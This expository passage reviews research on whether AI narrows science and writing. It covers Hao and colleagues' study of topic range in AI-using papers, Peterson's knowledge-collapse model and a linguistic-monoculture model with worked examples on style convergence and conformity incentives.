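*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) is the largest study of ideas in published work. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 applied AI methods. They then converted papers into embeddings and measured the range of topics covered by samples of papers. The typical sample of AI papers covered a range 4.63% smaller than the typical sample of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

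Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many researchers were working separately on the same popular problem. Individual scientists still had good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations, though the study could not establish that AI caused these differences.

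Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics in science by 4.63%, but their comparison doesn't quite show that. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and a set of papers can cover a narrower range of topics than the rest while still adding some that nobody else has studied. To find out whether science as a whole has narrowed, they would have to compare the range of all papers with what it would have been without AI.

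The study also has little to do with writing assistants. Most of the period it covers came before ChatGPT, and the AI methods were mainly tools for analysing data. The most likely explanation for the narrowing is that scientists who use these tools choose topics with plenty of data, where the tools work best. AI could plausibly reduce the variety of research in this way, but the effect comes from the choice of problem and doesn't involve the style of the papers.

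### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) modelled how a society could lose knowledge when AI makes the most common ideas easier to obtain. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for.

In the model, knowledge is a bell-shaped curve with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn traditionally, learn through AI, or not learn at all. Traditional learning draws a sample from the whole curve. AI costs less but draws only from the middle. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge, and each learner gains according to how far their sample moves public knowledge toward the true curve. People estimate the value of each kind of learning from earlier rounds. Every ten rounds,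 a new generation takes the public knowledge it inherits as the full range of knowledge.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap:

H(p, q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p − √q)² dx )

After nine generations, the distance from the truth was 0.09 if AI cost as much as traditional learning, 0.22 if it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it was half the price. Peterson describes the last two as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth than the first, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09, so one of those figures must be wrong.

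Collapse isn't inevitable in the model, because rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, and people who notice this quickly enough go back to traditional learning. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails but doesn't keep getting narrower. The result also depends on how much the AI leaves out. By default, it leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of the curve. If it leaves out only what lies beyond two standard deviations, the effect is minimal.

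The model therefore shows how collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. Peterson chose the default cut-off instead of estimating it from real models. The rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues found suggests that the cut-off isn't fixed and may have moved outward.

A newer model, in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reaches the same outcome by a different route. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them the answer, they make less effort and shared knowledge grows more slowly. A critique, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), objects that the result depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. That assumption looks doubtful. Hao and colleagues, for example,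 mention AI systems that have discovered new methods of matrix multiplication.

### A model of linguistic monoculture

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model the convergence of styles instead of ideas. Each author has a preferred style r, and the language model has a style q. With repeated use, the author's writing settles at a mixture of the two:

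a = (1 − λ) · r + λ · q

The weight λ measures how strongly an author tends to conform to the model's style. At 0 she keeps her own style, and at 1 she adopts the model's completely. If two authors have the same λ, the difference between their styles is multiplied by 1 − λ, as in the earlier calculation for rewritten texts.

Suppose Anna uses "but" for 90% of her contrasts and Ben for 10%, and both use "however" for the rest. The language model uses "but" for 20%. The table shows where their writing settles.

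| | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred style | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Fixed model, λ = 0.5 | 55% | 15% | 40 points |
| Fixed model, λ = 0.9 | 27% | 19% | 8 points |
| Fixed model, λ = 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Retrained model, λ = 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Personalized model, λ = 0.5 | 77% | 23% | 53 points |

As long as Anna and Ben conform equally, the difference between them disappears completely only when λ reaches 1.

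In the row for the retrained model, developers keep updating the model on what Anna and Ben write, giving each equal weight. The model's use of "but" moves from 20% to 50%, the average of the writers' preferences, while the gap between the writers stays at 40 points. Retraining changes the shared norm without making the writers more alike, which counters the claim that training on AI-influenced text must make homogenization worse. However, the gap stays the same only if everyone conforms equally. If Anna's λ is 0.8 and Ben's is 0, the gap is 24 points with a fixed model and 27 with a retrained one.

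The choice of measure can hide this result. When λ is 0.5, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between Anna and Ben is 0.13 bits with the fixed model and 0.12 with the retrained one, although the gap in percentage points is the same for both. Thejaswi and colleagues avoid the problem by also using a measure based on squared differences, which doesn't depend on where the norm lies.

In the last row, each author has a personal version of the model. Half of each update comes from that author's texts and half from the average of everyone's. This preserves more of the differences between authors, and giving more weight to each author's own texts preserves even more.

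All of these results depend on Anna's and Ben's preferences never changing. If people come to prefer whatever they have been writing, even weak influence adds up. Suppose each use of the assistant moves both authors 10% of the way from their current style to the model's. After 20 uses, the gap has fallen from 80 points to about 10, and it keeps shrinking. The trial that found no lasting effect covered only a single session, and it would take months of use to show which assumption is right.

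### Why writers may conform too much

Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much people would choose to conform. In their model, authors gain from writing close to the norm, because readers find it clear and polished. They lose by departing from their preferred style, and they gain from being different from other authors. Call the strengths of these motives b, c and θ. If all authors have the same motives and b is greater than 2θ, each author's own best choice and the best choice for the group are:

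λ(own) = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

λ(group) = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

With b at 3 and both c and θ at 1, each author chooses a λ of 2/3, but 1/2 would be best for the authors as a group. When Anna moves toward the norm, Ben stands out less from her, and she ignores his loss. Authors therefore keep a third of their distance from the norm, while the group's best choice would keep half and leave 2.25 times as much diversity, measured by squared differences. Thejaswi and colleagues call this ratio the price of monoculture.

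The formulas assume that authors differ from the model in unrelated ways, as Anna and Ben would if her peculiarity were her use of "but" and his were very long sentences. The pair in the table doesn't fit this assumption. The result depends on θ, which nobody has measured. If authors don't care about being distinctive, θ is 0, the two formulas agree, and nobody conforms too much. The calculation also counts only the authors' gains and losses, so the best level of conformity could be higher if readers benefit from a more uniform style.

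Thejaswi and colleagues say that they model linguistic features, not meaning, reasoning or perspective. A high price of monoculture would therefore mean that authors had lost some of the distinctiveness they valued, not that they had run out of ideas.

### What people gain from shared conventions

Some convergence in style is useful. Scientists put their methods in the same part of a paper and describe standard procedures in standard phrases, so readers can find and compare them quickly. This may make new ideas easier to notice, because readers don't have to work through an unfamiliar presentation. Thejaswi and colleagues accept that shared conventions can improve clarity and reduce errors, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that too much diversity makes it harder for people to coordinate and communicate.

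A standard language can also reduce bias against people who speak nonstandard dialects, as Sourati and colleagues note, and the same reasoning applies to people writing in a second language. A reviewer might mark down a sound paper because its author, whose first language has no articles, keeps leaving out "the". An assistant can supply the missing words in seconds, while a professional editor would charge for it. In the British experiment on political paragraphs, readers thought AI-assisted writers were more likely to be native speakers, so an assistant can hide the signs that lead to this kind of penalty.

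If AI assistants help more researchers who speak English as a second language get published, a journal's style could become more uniform while its range of ideas grows. AI-assisted writing is growing fastest among less established scientists in non-English-speaking countries. To test whether they are adding to the range of ideas, a researcher could count the distinct claims or topics in a journal before and after ChatGPT's release, with and without papers by authors new to the journal.

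But Sourati and colleagues argue that models favour the styles of Western, affluent and highly educated people and make those styles seem like the standard for clear or intelligent writing. People who already write that way change very little when they conform to the shared norm. In the example with a fixed model and a λ of 0.5, Anna's use of "but" changes by 35 percentage points and Ben's by only 5, because Ben already wrote much as the model does.
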